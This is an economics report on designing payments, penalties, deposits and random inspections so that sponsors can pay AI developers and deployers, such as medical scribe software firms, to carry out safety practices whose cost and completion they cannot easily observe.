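# Paying AI developers and deployers for safety practices when monitoring is costly

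## Why anyone would pay AI firms for safety work

Governments, charitable funders, insurers and large technology companies can pay other firms to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. They may pay for testing a system before release, controlling who has access to it, watching for incidents once people use it, or having a person check its output. This report calls each such defined piece of work a safety practice, and whoever pays for it the sponsor. The sponsor knows less than the firm about what the work costs and whether it has been done, and finding out is expensive. Inspecting a small firm can cost more than the safety work itself.

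### From the model to the clinic

Suppose a clinic uses software to turn consultations into medical notes. At least three organisations are involved in producing each note. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose model. A medical software firm adapts that model and sells the product, and the clinic uses the product with its patients. The software firm and the clinic are both deployers, a term for anyone who adapts or uses a model.

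The Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by a co-author of a recent economic model of AI regulation, examines much the same case. The developer decides how to train the model, runs general tests, builds safeguards and writes the documentation. The software firm handles clinical validation, further training on its own data, human review and error monitoring. Neither can do the other's job, because the developer cannot foresee every clinical use and the software firm cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model.

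The clinic alone is responsible for some of the safety work. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a health organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train its staff, and make sure users approve each output before anyone acts on it. It should also collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and confirm that the product works with its patients' accents. The position of the microphone also matters, and a developer cannot check it remotely.

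Staff from Ontario's health agency and health ministry tested these products from 20 vendors and found at least one problem with every vendor's product, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. More than half of the vendors' products gave incorrect medical information, including misidentified drugs; 45% fabricated content, and 30% left out information. The figures cover tools in use through summer 2025, and the products have changed quickly since.

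Only a handful of companies develop AI at the frontier, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Deployers are numerous, though nobody seems to have a good count. OpenAI claimed a million business customers in November 2025, but that figure includes organisations whose staff merely use ChatGPT at work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone*). Deployers also differ in their resources and in the harm their errors can cause. A two-doctor practice, for example, lacks the safety department that a hospital group has. A travel agency's chatbot may misstate the terms for cancelling a booking, which is a nuisance, while a wrong drug in a medical note may injure someone. One inspection routine, or one price, seems unlikely to suit them all.

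### Why firms do too little

The patient, who chose neither the model nor the software, is the person most exposed to a wrong drug in a medical note. The clinic bears some of the cost, since NHS England warns that health organisations may still be liable for claims. The model's developer may bear very little of it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how a developer's incentive to invest in safety can be weakened even when its customers value safety. In the model, one developer serves several competing deployers, and only the deployers suffer when accidents happen. The developer pays for safety before it bargains over access fees. It can't take back that spending when it bargains, and each deployer keeps part of the benefit. Suppose, hypothetically, that safety training costs the developer $10 million and is worth $15 million to its customers. If bargaining gives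 the developer half of that value, it recovers only $7.5 million and has no reason to do the training, even though the developer and its customers together would gain from it.

Competition among deployers, by contrast, encourages safety spending. Safer software lowers a deployer's accident costs, which helps it win business from rivals. In Tsoy's model, deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. That benchmark leaves out the public's interests, so the result does not show that deployers spend enough, but it does show that a sponsor should not assume every firm neglects safety. The model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

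In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly distinguishes everyday faults from disasters. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a firm that fixes the problem sells more. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward, or not soon enough to matter to a startup under pressure to grow. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, supports this with reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, because experts' wishes do not measure what firms spend. Still, the reasoning implies that a sponsor has the least reason to pay firms to fix frequent, visible errors.

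Safety findings also help rivals. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that several firms can use the same tool for keeping AI behaviour in line with its intended purpose, and that competitors can easily copy it once it is released. The inventor pays the whole cost but collects only a fraction of the value. Economists give the same reason for public grants to basic research. This reasoning does not apply to all safety work. Trout observes that firms already refine established training methods at their own expense, and expects the shortfall mainly in exploratory research, where the costs come early and the benefits spread widely.

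Finally, nobody can make a firm pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the probability from 2% to 1%. An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%. Moving from the basic programme to the advanced one therefore costs an extra $40 million and reduces expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) by $1 billion. But even if the law makes the developer pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Its own expected loss falls by just $25 million, which is less than the extra $40 million, so it stops at the basic programme.

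Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, but many startups could not. Part of that list is already out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that it reached $9 billion by the end of 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter.

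Smaller companies reach the limit much sooner. Character.AI, which lets users chat with artificial characters, was worth $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits from families who allege that its chatbots harmed their children and contributed to two suicides. It had reached preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Those settlements were neither final nor paid, according to *Character.AI ist insolvent* on the German site F-NEWS, which cites Reuters.

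In December Character.AI announced plans, subject to a judge's approval, to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two deals would bring in less than $45 million in cash for a company once worth $1 billion. Lawsuits were only one cause of its troubles. Character.AI also blamed computing and staff costs, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A firm with so few assets left has little to fear from another claim.

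### What the sponsor cannot see

Economists study this kind of arrangement as a problem between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. The everyday version is familiar enough. A family going away for a month pays a neighbour to look in on the house each day. They cannot see whether she comes. This is moral hazard: the payer cannot observe what the other side does after the money changes hands. (Writers on insurance, Friedman among them, use the term for the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost.)

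The family also does not know, when it sets the fee, whether the neighbour already passes the door every morning or would have to make a special trip. This problem is called adverse selection, and it arises when the payer does not know the other side's costs or risks when making the offer. If the family offers the same modest fee to the whole street, the people who accept will be those who find the visit easy and those who do not intend to come.

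When a family pays a neighbour to water its plants while it is away, the payment must meet two conditions. She must be no worse off than if she had refused (the participation constraint), and she must do at least as well by visiting as by taking the fee and staying at home (the incentive constraint). A larger fee helps with only the first, because she collects it either way. To meet the second, the family needs some chance of finding out whether she visited, perhaps from a cousin who drops by, and some money to withhold if the plants are dead.

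The medical software firm is in the same position as the neighbour. A sponsor pays it to test the product on patients with different accents, and receives a report. A report on a thorough test may look much like a report on a hasty one, and the sponsor can tell them apart only by examining the recordings or repeating the work. Public bodies often check less than this. NHS England's registry of suppliers, for example, relies on self-certification, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the paperwork is complete. The next section covers how much to pay and how often to check. Economists have studied hidden effort, hidden costs, imperfect inspection, supply chains and competition separately, and the following sections combine their theories.

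### Subsidies, fines, mandates and liability

Fining firms that skip safety work can have the same effect on their immediate decision as paying firms that do it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a practice costs the software firm $8,000. A sponsor could pay the firm $10,000 for doing it, or a regulator could fine the firm $10,000 for skipping it. Either way, the firm would save $8,000 but lose $10,000 by skipping it, so it does the work, provided that someone checks.

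The subsidy and the fine differ in who pays. Under the subsidy the firm finishes $2,000 ahead at the sponsor's expense, while under the fine it finishes $8,000 behind, though it may pass some of that loss on to the clinic through higher prices. Over time, the threat of a fine drives out firms whose products barely broke even, which is a good result if those products did more harm than good. A subsidy keeps such firms in the market and may attract others, so the number of risky products can grow even as each one becomes safer. A sponsor that looks only at the firms it pays will miss this growth.

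A mandate, meaning a legal duty to carry out the practice, also leaves the cost with the firm. Tsoy found that minimum safety levels raise investment, but that strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or lead the developer to leave the market. Who has the duty also matters. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak requirement on deployers alone can lower overall safety because the developer cuts back. Mandates still require inspection. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a tender that required vendors of medical note-taking software to submit assessments of security threats and privacy. The province's buyers approved 20 vendors, even though five had not submitted the assessments and 11 had supplied no outside audit report or security certification.

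Liability, the duty to compensate victims, does not require inspecting firms in advance. A firm pays only when harm occurs and a court holds it responsible. If the firm must pay regardless of fault, extra care is not worth the money, as in the calculation for the $5 billion developer. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, because extra care then gives the developer a chance of avoiding the loss entirely.

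Ramakrishnan also points out that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a problem that better rules would not fix. A subsidy has an advantage here because a sponsor can pay a firm to investigate. The payment may have to be generous, though, because a firm that expects its findings to be used in court will count that among its costs.

The choice of instrument matters most when a firm has few assets. Fines and damages can't take more than the firm owns. A regulator enforcing a mandate can also take the product off the market, which is a serious threat even to a firm with no money, but any clinic using it then loses its software. A subsidy gives the sponsor leverage over a poor firm because the sponsor can withhold payment until the firm passes a check, though the firm must finance the work while it waits. If the sponsor wants a penalty larger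 than the payment, the extra amount is again limited by what the firm owns.

### Two objections to paying

The first objection is that public money would go to rich companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to You and Bye. A company of that size can afford its own testing, and if it would have done the testing anyway, the subsidy buys no extra testing. Economists use the word additionality for the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without the payment.

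The objection is much weaker against payments to a small software firm or a clinic. It also applies specifically to public sponsors, and an insurer or a large developer could pay instead. The objection seems mostly right for the largest developers, with one exception. A rich developer's safety findings can still leak to competitors, so there is still reason to pay it for work that others can use, such as published test methods. There is little reason to pay it to fix errors that its own customers complain about.

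The second objection is an older one from environmental policy, where critics complain that subsidies pay polluters to stop polluting. They argue that those who create a risk ought to bear its cost, and that paying them to reduce it rewards whoever was most careless. Defenders can answer that a sponsor need only pay for practices beyond what the law already requires, and can leave firms liable for the harm they cause. They can also point out that when a firm is bankrupt, a patient injured by its product gets little compensation, even if the firm ought to pay.

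Another reply borrows from Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability. AI products benefit many people who never pay for them, so making developers pay for all the harm when they collect only part of the benefit may drive worthwhile products off the market. That supports sparing firms some of the cost of safety, but it does not show that they should profit from safety work.

None of these replies addresses firms that manipulate the scheme. A sponsor that wants to pay only for additional work has to know what each firm would have done unpaid, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate their reluctance. If the sponsor pays only for new safety practices, firms can put off cheap improvements until the scheme opens, but if it also pays for existing ones, some of the money goes to firms that adopted them without being paid.

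## How much to pay one firm and how often to inspect it

Suppose for now that the sponsor knows what a safety practice would cost a firm, and knows that the firm would not carry it out unpaid. Neither assumption is realistic, and the next section deals with costs the sponsor cannot see. These assumptions set aside adverse selection and leave moral hazard. The sponsor wants the cheapest combination of payment and inspection that makes the work worth doing for the firm.

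### The basic contract

Suppose the medical software firm has grown, and a sponsor wants it to run a full clinical test of its product before a major release. The firm claims to have run the test and receives a payment, s. The sponsor then inspects with probability p, at a cost of m per inspection. If the firm skipped the test, an inspection detects this with probability d, the detection rate, and the firm must return s and also pay a penalty, F. For now, a firm that ran the test always passes inspection.

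Let k be the firm's net cost, meaning what the test costs after subtracting anything the firm itself gains from it, such as fewer complaints. A firm that does the work ends up with s − k, and a firm that stays out of the scheme ends up with nothing. The participation constraint is therefore:

s ≥ k

A firm that claims the payment and skips the work keeps s unless an inspection exposes it. The chance of exposure is p × d, and exposure costs the firm s + F, so on average cheating leaves it with s − p × d × (s + F). Doing the work pays at least as well if s − k is no smaller than this. The s at the front of each expression cancels, which leaves the incentive constraint:

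p × d × (s + F) ≥ k

The left side is what a firm that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves by cheating. The payment still appears on the left only because the sponsor can take it back.

The sponsor's expected cost is s + p × m. Usually the cheapest plan is to pay exactly k and inspect just often enough to satisfy the incentive constraint, which means setting p = k / (d × (s + F)). If this value is more than 1, even inspecting every time isn't enough, and the sponsor has to raise the payment so that the firm has more to lose.

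An invented example shows how much the penalty matters. The test costs the firm $100,000, an inspection costs the sponsor $20,000, and an inspection exposes a cheat 80% of the time. If the sponsor can impose a $400,000 penalty, it pays $100,000 and inspects a quarter of the time, for an expected total of $105,000. If it can impose no penalty, a $100,000 payment is too little even if the sponsor always inspects, because a cheat would save $100,000 by skipping the test and expect to lose only $80,000. The sponsor must then pay $125,000 and always inspect, for a total of $145,000.

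| Penalty | Payment | Inspection probability | Expected inspection cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $125,000 | 100% | $20,000 | $145,000 |
| $25,000 | $100,000 | 100% | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 62.5% | $12,500 | $112,500 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | 12.5% | $2,500 | $102,500 |

The first $25,000 of penalty saves the sponsor $25,000, while the next $875,000 saves only $17,500 more. A sponsor that cannot arrange a large penalty should therefore still try hard to arrange a small one.

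Without a penalty, the sponsor has to let the firm make a profit of $25,000 so that it has something to lose if it is caught cheating. The firm earns this profit even though the sponsor knows its costs. Less reliable inspections raise the price further. If an inspection exposed cheating only half the time, the sponsor would have to pay $200,000 for $100,000 of work and still inspect every time.

Paying more than necessary in order to inspect less makes sense for a sponsor only if inspections are very expensive. With the $400,000 penalty, a higher payment saves money only if a single inspection costs more than $2 million. With no penalty, the threshold falls to $125,000, and it is lower still for a small firm with cheaper safety work.

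At exactly 25%, the firm is indifferent between working and cheating, and the calculation assumes that it works. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, instead assume that people who claim benefits or credit do whatever is worst for the payer when they are indifferent. Under that assumption, an optimal audit policy may not exist, because the payer can always move a little closer to the point of indifference but must never reach it. This matters little in practice, since inspecting 26% of the time instead of 25% would cost the sponsor an extra $200.

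### Large penalties and few inspections

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. Suppose offenders care only about the average punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If the state halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine, the average punishment and the number of offences stay the same, but the state needs fewer police and courts. By the same reasoning, it should keep going until fines are enormous and there is almost no enforcement.

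By the same reasoning, with a penalty of $12.4 million the sponsor would need to inspect only 1% of the time, at an average cost of $200. Das and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the payer worse off.

Actual penalties vary widely. According to Das and colleagues, China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the turnover from the illegal sale, while a driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. The firm that loses its $100,000 payment and another $400,000 loses five times what it was paid, which is at the bottom of the Chinese range. If a sponsor could charge only a fee as small as Virginia's, the penalty would probably have almost no effect.

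There are several reasons to stop well short of Becker's limit, and he gave one himself. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, so a larger fine can make enforcement harder. Similarly, a sponsor's staff might find reasons to call a failed inspection inconclusive if a $12 million penalty would close a firm whose software hundreds of clinics use.

A large penalty also gives firms more reason to hide what they have done. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, study firms that can spend money to avoid detection. They find that the largest possible fine is still best when inspections are a surprise, but a smaller one may be better when the regulator announces them in advance, because a higher fine encourages more concealment. This seems important for AI testing, since much of the evidence consists of files.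 A firm with a week's notice could run a hurried test and write it up as a careful one. Surprise visits are harder to arrange if the inspector needs the firm's engineers to explain the system, but the sponsor could at least keep secret which records it will ask for.

The most serious obstacle is that many firms are judgment-proof. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) models audits of people who can never surrender more than their wealth, which rules out Becker's solution of large penalties and rare inspections. For the sponsor, F is the amount it could actually collect, even if the contract sets a higher penalty. If a firm has $400,000, the sponsor can collect only that much of a $12.4 million penalty, and inspecting just 1% of the time because the contract specifies the larger amount would make cheating profitable for the firm.

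### Paying late and taking deposits

The sponsor may struggle to recover even its own payment. Suppose it pays in advance, and the firm spends half the money on salaries and has no other assets. The sponsor can recover only the other half. If it always inspects and imposes no further penalty, it would have to pay $250,000 for the $100,000 test, because an inspection catches a firm that skips the test 80% of the time, and the firm then loses only $125,000. Recovering a payment this way, often called a clawback, works best against firms that could have afforded a penalty anyway.

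Paying in arrears, after any inspection, avoids the problem, but the firm must then finance the test itself. If it borrows for a year at 10%, the test costs it $110,000, and the sponsor must pay $137,500 instead of $125,000. This is still far cheaper than paying $250,000 in advance. But some startups could not borrow the money at any reasonable rate, and they will not take part if the sponsor pays only in arrears.

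A sponsor can also ask for a deposit, which the firm gets back unless it fails an inspection. The deposit then serves as a penalty that the sponsor already holds. But at 10% interest, tying up $400,000 for a year costs the firm $40,000, and the sponsor must raise its payment to compensate. The scheme then costs the sponsor almost $145,000, about the same as with no penalty. With a deposit of around $60,000, the sponsor pays the firm $106,000, inspects three-quarters of the time, and spends about $121,000 in all. If the deposit earns interest for the firm, a larger one becomes worthwhile.

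In *Optimal Inspection under Moral Hazard and Limited Liability of Polluter*, Shinkuma, Hibiki and Sawada (2022) develop a more ambitious deposit scheme for catastrophic pollution, such as a nuclear accident or an oil tanker spill. The firm in their model is judgment-proof, and the government can see how much care the firm takes only by inspecting. In the best scheme, the government asks the firm to deposit in advance everything it can pay beyond the cost of the required precautions. The government refunds money only if an inspection finds that the firm complied. If the inspection finds that the firm did not comply, the government takes whatever the firm has left.

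The more a firm can pay, the less often the government has to inspect. Once the firm's means exceed twice the cost of the required precautions, inspection becomes almost unnecessary. This is because a firm that complies gets its deposit back on average, through rare but very large refunds, while a firm that cheats never gets a refund. If the deposit is larger than the cost of complying, the firm does better on average by complying.

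Rare inspections require impractically large refunds. If the government inspects one firm in 1,000, a compliant firm that deposits $100,000 needs a refund of $100 million when inspected to break even on average. Very few firms would accept that gamble, and very few sponsors could be trusted to pay. The scheme also relies on error-free inspections. The general claim that putting more money at stake reduces the number of inspections needed is much more believable than this extreme case.

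Shinkuma and colleagues also find that when inspections cost money, the government should require somewhat less precaution than it would if they were free. A sponsor should likewise count the cost of inspection when choosing which practices to pay for. A test worth $130,000 to the public is worth buying if the test and its inspection together cost $105,000, but not if they cost $145,000.

### Public money

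So far the sponsor has tried to spend as little as possible. That goal fits an insurer or a charitable fund. A government may count the firm's profit as a gain, since it goes to somebody. But the government also has to raise the money through taxes, which discourage some work and investment, so each dollar it spends costs society more than a dollar.

Suppose each dollar raised through taxes costs society $1.20. With the $400,000 penalty, society spends $100,000 on the test and $5,000 on inspection, and loses another $21,000 through taxation, for a total of $126,000. Without the penalty, the total is $149,000, so the penalty saves society $23,000. The sponsor saves more, $40,000, because its savings include $25,000 that would otherwise go to the firm.

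If each dollar paid out truly cost only $1.10, a government that could impose no penalty and counted the firm's profit as a public gain would do best to pay about $166,000 and inspect three-quarters of the time. Paying the firm an extra dollar would waste only ten cents, while an inspection uses up people's work. That policy would be hard to defend to taxpayers, particularly if the firm were rich. The argument for generous payments and light inspection depends on valuing the firm's profits, and a sponsor that cares mainly about safety has better uses for the money.

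### Which claims to check, and why at random

The contract so far has the sponsor inspect only firms that claim the payment. This follows a principle from the theory of costly state verification, which studies contracts where one side knows the facts and the other must pay to learn them. The theory began with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979).

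In Townsend's example, an investor finances a firm's project, and only the firm knows how much the project earns unless there is a costly audit. Without an audit, the repayment must be a fixed sum, because if it depended on reported earnings, the firm would report whichever figure cost it least. The firm will ask for an audit only when this lets it pay less, and under the best contract this happens only when earnings are low. The result looks like ordinary debt, where the firm repays a fixed amount and outsiders examine its books only if it says it can't. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, since small losses lead to no claim and no investigation.

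In both cases the checks fall on reports that save or earn money for whoever makes them. A borrower gains by understating its earnings, whereas a subsidised AI firm gains by overstating its safety work, so the sponsor should check firms that say they did the work. If the scheme pays more for a thorough test than for a basic one, claims for thorough tests need more checking. Das and colleagues derive near-optimal policies that leave the lowest-paying claims unaudited.

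Townsend first assumed that each report either always leads to an audit or never does. He then showed, with an example, that this can be wasteful. If an audit is certain and a liar loses everything, lying is much worse than telling the truth. The investor can therefore audit a little less often without tempting anyone to lie, and both sides can share the savings. Townsend recognised that this weakened his explanation of debt, which relied on fixed rules. In the safety contract with the $400,000 penalty, if the sponsor always inspected, a firm that cheated would expect to lose $400,000 to save $100,000, so three-quarters of the inspections would be unnecessary.

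Border and Sobel took the analysis further. In their model, a collector, who could be a tax official or a bandit, doesn't know how much each person owns but can pay to find out. In an efficient scheme, people who report more wealth pay more and face fewer audits, and the collector never audits those who report the most. In one example with three levels of wealth, the collector audits 60% of the lowest reports, 20% of the middle ones and none of the highest.

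Border and Sobel also found that a person who reports truthfully should never be worse off after an audit, and will often receive a rebate. Rebates are useful because only honest people receive them. Suppose the collector raises the ordinary tax a little and lowers the charge after a clean audit, so that honest people pay the same on average. Liars now pay more if they aren't audited and get no rebate if they are, so lying becomes less attractive at no cost to the collector. In parallel work that Border and Sobel discuss, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied taxpayers who dislike risk. In their model too, the collector benefits from auditing some reports at random and rewarding people whose reports prove true.

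A sponsor could use the same idea by paying for passed inspections instead of claims. For the firm that can pay no penalty, the sponsor could inspect half the claims and pay $250,000 for each pass, rather than $125,000 for every claim. A firm that does the work still receives $125,000 on average. A cheat passes only one inspection in five, so it expects $25,000, the same as an honest firm's profit. The sponsor's total falls from $145,000 to $135,000. If it inspected one claim in ten and paid $1.25 million for a pass, the total would fall to $127,000.

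It can't get below $125,000 this way, because some cheats also pass and collect the bonus. A firm with no spare money would also have to spend $100,000 for only a chance of being paid. Even odds might be tolerable for a firm that makes many claims a year, but one-in-ten odds would suit very few firms.

### Will the sponsor keep inspecting?

All of these results assume that the sponsor carries out the inspections it announced. But if firms believe the threat and do the work, each inspection costs $20,000 and finds nothing wrong, which gives the sponsor a reason to skip it. An official with a tight budget could cancel this year's inspections without any immediate effect on safety, but once firms expect the cancellation, they have no reason to do the work.

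Suppose the sponsor inspects only when it expects to recover at least the cost of the inspection. With the $400,000 penalty, each exposed cheat brings in $500,000. Inspections expose 80% of the cheats they examine, so inspecting is worthwhile only if at least 5% of claims are false. If fewer claims were false, the sponsor would stop inspecting and cheating would become attractive again. The scheme therefore settles at about one false claim in 20. Without the penalty, at least one claim in five would have to be false for inspection to be worthwhile. A larger penalty therefore also helps by making inspections pay for themselves at a lower rate of cheating.

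This calculation keeps the contract fixed. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, lets the payer redesign the contract knowing it will later be tempted to skip the audit. Some cheating remains, and the payer audits more often than if it could commit in advance. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion about insurance. When an insurer can't commit to checking claims, customers sometimes exaggerate their losses, and the best available policy overpays large claims and on average underpays small ones.

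A public promise to inspect at a given rate is of limited help because, as *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out, random inspection is extremely difficult for outsiders to monitor. A sponsor that promised to inspect a quarter of claims but inspected 15% could blame bad luck for a while, and nobody can easily tell whether an inspector looked carefully. Townsend's model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides trust a device, such as an urn, to make the draw. A sponsor could do something similar by drawing claim numbers in public and publishing how many inspections it completed, though this would not prove that the inspections were done well.

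Another solution is to delegate the inspections. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) shows that a government can get the full benefit of commitment by handing control of tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on a few publicly visible totals. The government would do less well if it kept control and promised to act on the same totals itself. An AI sponsor might hire an independent inspection body with its own multi-year budget, so that cancelling visits would save the sponsor nothing. The body's pay would also need to reward careful visits, which are hard for an outsider to count.

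### Firms that care about risk

The incentive constraint compares average payoffs, which assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk. A firm that dislikes risk is easier to deter from cheating under the basic contract, because its payoff is uncertain only if it cheats. Suppose the firm owns $500,000 and cares about proportional changes in its wealth, so that losing half would hurt as much as doubling would please. If it does the work, it keeps $500,000. If it cheats, it ends up with $600,000, or $100,000 if it is exposed. Inspecting 13% of the time would deter this firm, about half the rate in the original example. This advantage disappears when honest firms also face risk, as they do with large bonuses or inspections that sometimes fail them by mistake.

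Other firms may welcome risk. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. In his model, this pattern means that offenders like risk, and huge fines with rare enforcement are then no longer the best policy. A startup that will run out of cash in six months may behave the same way. If cheating saves it enough money to survive until the next funding round, it gains a great deal, and if an inspection exposes it, it only fails a little sooner. For such a firm, inspecting more often and holding back payment until after the inspections seems better than imposing a large penalty.

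A sponsor may be able to avoid inspections by paying for good results. In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, Yoo and Giannetti model a user who pays an AI developer to bring a system closer to human ethical aims but can't see how hard the developer tries. If the developer is indifferent to risk, the user can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep all the measurable benefits. The developer then gains the full value of its effort, and the outcome is as good as if the user could observe that effort. A developer that dislikes risk would need extra pay to accept such uncertain earnings.

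The arrangement also requires a developer rich enough to pay the fee in a bad year, and measurable benefits. A drop in transcription errors might qualify. Prevented disasters can't be measured, and a year without a disaster doesn't show that a firm was careful, because a careless firm will usually avoid one too.

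## Firms with different costs

The basic contract depends on k, the firm's net cost, which a real sponsor will rarely know. A thorough test may be almost free for a software firm that already has the recordings, clinicians and demanding customers, but expensive for one that has to start from nothing. Both firms have a reason to tell the sponsor that testing is expensive. Tsoy avoids this problem by assuming that every deployer has the same costs, and leaves firms with different costs to future work.

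### One payment for everyone

In this example with invented figures, a sponsor wants 100 medical software firms to run a clinical test. Forty of them, the willing firms, would run it unpaid because their customers insist on it, and their net cost is treated as zero. Thirty mid-cost firms have a net cost of $50,000 each, and 30 high-cost firms have a net cost of $120,000 each. The sponsor knows these totals but cannot tell which firm is which. The example also assumes that inspections stop firms from lying about whether they ran the test, and it ignores the cost of inspections.

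| Payment per firm | Firms paid | Total cost | Tests added | Cost per added test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 70 | $3.5 million | 30 | $117,000 |
| $120,000 | 100 | $12 million | 60 | $200,000 |

Additionality is 43% with the smaller payment, because only 30 of the 70 subsidised tests are extra, and 60% with the larger one. But the 30 tests added by the larger payment cost the sponsor another $8.5 million, or $283,000 each, although each costs the firm only $120,000. The sponsor's cost is higher because, to attract the high-cost firms, it also has to pay another $70,000 to each of the 70 firms that would have accepted $50,000.

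A firm's information rent is the amount it keeps above its net cost because the sponsor cannot observe that cost. With the $120,000 payment, each willing firm keeps the whole sum and each mid-cost firm keeps $70,000. These rents total $6.9 million of the $12 million. A sponsor that could observe every firm's cost would get the same 60 extra tests for $5.1 million.

Because of these rents, a sponsor may buy too little safety. If a test is worth $200,000 to the public, the high-cost firms ought to run it, but a sponsor concerned only with its budget will not pay $283,000 for each one. A government that counts firms' profits as a public gain might. If each dollar of public money costs society an extra 20 cents, each of the last 30 tests takes $120,000 of work and loses about $57,000 through taxation, for a total of $177,000, which is less than the test is worth.

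Hidden costs also make inspection more expensive. High-cost firms save the most by cheating, so the sponsor must inspect often enough to deter them. With the earlier $400,000 penalty and 80% detection rate, it must inspect 14% of claims when it pays $50,000 and 29% when it pays $120,000. The willing firms have no reason to cheat, but the sponsor can't identify them, so it inspects them just as often.

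Governments that pay landowners to protect nature have faced the same problem for decades. *Asymmetric Information and Contract Design for Payments for Environmental Services* (Ferraro, 2005) reports that 71% of the forest protection contracts in a Costa Rican scheme covered land designated for the lowest-value uses. The owners of that land gave up little by signing.

The simplest remedy Ferraro discusses is to look for visible features that are correlated with cost and hard to fake, such as soil type or distance from a road. An AI sponsor might look at a firm's customers. If it learned that 30 of the 40 willing firms sell to hospital groups that demand the test, it could exclude those 30 and pay $50,000 to each of the remaining 40 low- and mid-cost firms. Each added test would then cost $67,000 instead of $117,000.

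Firms may change the feature if enough money depends on it. In *Audits or Distortions* (Zilberman 2011), entrepreneurs hire a less profitable number of workers so that the tax agency will think they earn less. A software firm could similarly ask a hospital to leave the testing requirement out of its contract, even though the firm would still run the test.

### Letting firms choose a package

A sponsor can also offer several packages and learn about firms from what they choose. Suppose it adds a basic test, which costs a mid-cost firm $20,000 and a high-cost firm $40,000. If it pays $40,000 for the basic test, high-cost firms break even and accept. But a mid-cost firm could now make $20,000 on the basic test, so the sponsor has to raise the payment for the thorough test to $70,000 for that firm to keep choosing it, and the willing firms collect the higher payment too.

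This menu costs $6.1 million, which is $2.6 million more than paying a flat $50,000 for the thorough test. The extra money buys 30 basic tests at $87,000 each, more than twice what they cost the firms. Buying another 30 thorough tests instead would cost $8.5 million.

In a well-designed menu, the lowest-cost firms do the full amount of work and keep a rent, meaning payment above their costs, while the highest-cost firms do too little and keep no rent. The high-cost firms may end up doing much less work. In Ferraro's example, keeping a piece of land pristine costs one owner $200 and another $20,000. One workable menu offers $382 for pristine land and $201 for land that scores 10 out of 100. The low-cost owner chooses the first offer and keeps $182. The high-cost owner chooses the second, keeps $1, and delivers a tenth of the quality.

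Another kind of menu uses the firm's accounts. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) considers a regulator who can see what a firm spent but not why. High spending may mean that the work was hard or the managers were careless. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes the remedy as a menu of contracts in which the price is partly fixed in advance and partly follows actual costs. A firm that expects low costs chooses a mostly fixed price and keeps what it saves, while a firm that expects high costs prefers to share them with the regulator.

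In the invented example, suppose the mid-cost and willing firms each spend $50,000 on the thorough test, and the willing firms earn it back from customers. The sponsor offers each firm either a fixed payment of $60,000 or full repayment of its spending. Firms on full repayment have no reason to economise, so each spends an extra $20,000 on things worth only $10,000 to it. A mid-cost firm gains $10,000 either way, and we can assume it takes the fixed payment, as the willing firms do. The high-cost firms take full repayment and spend $140,000 each. The sponsor pays $8.4 million in total, compared with $12 million under a uniform payment.

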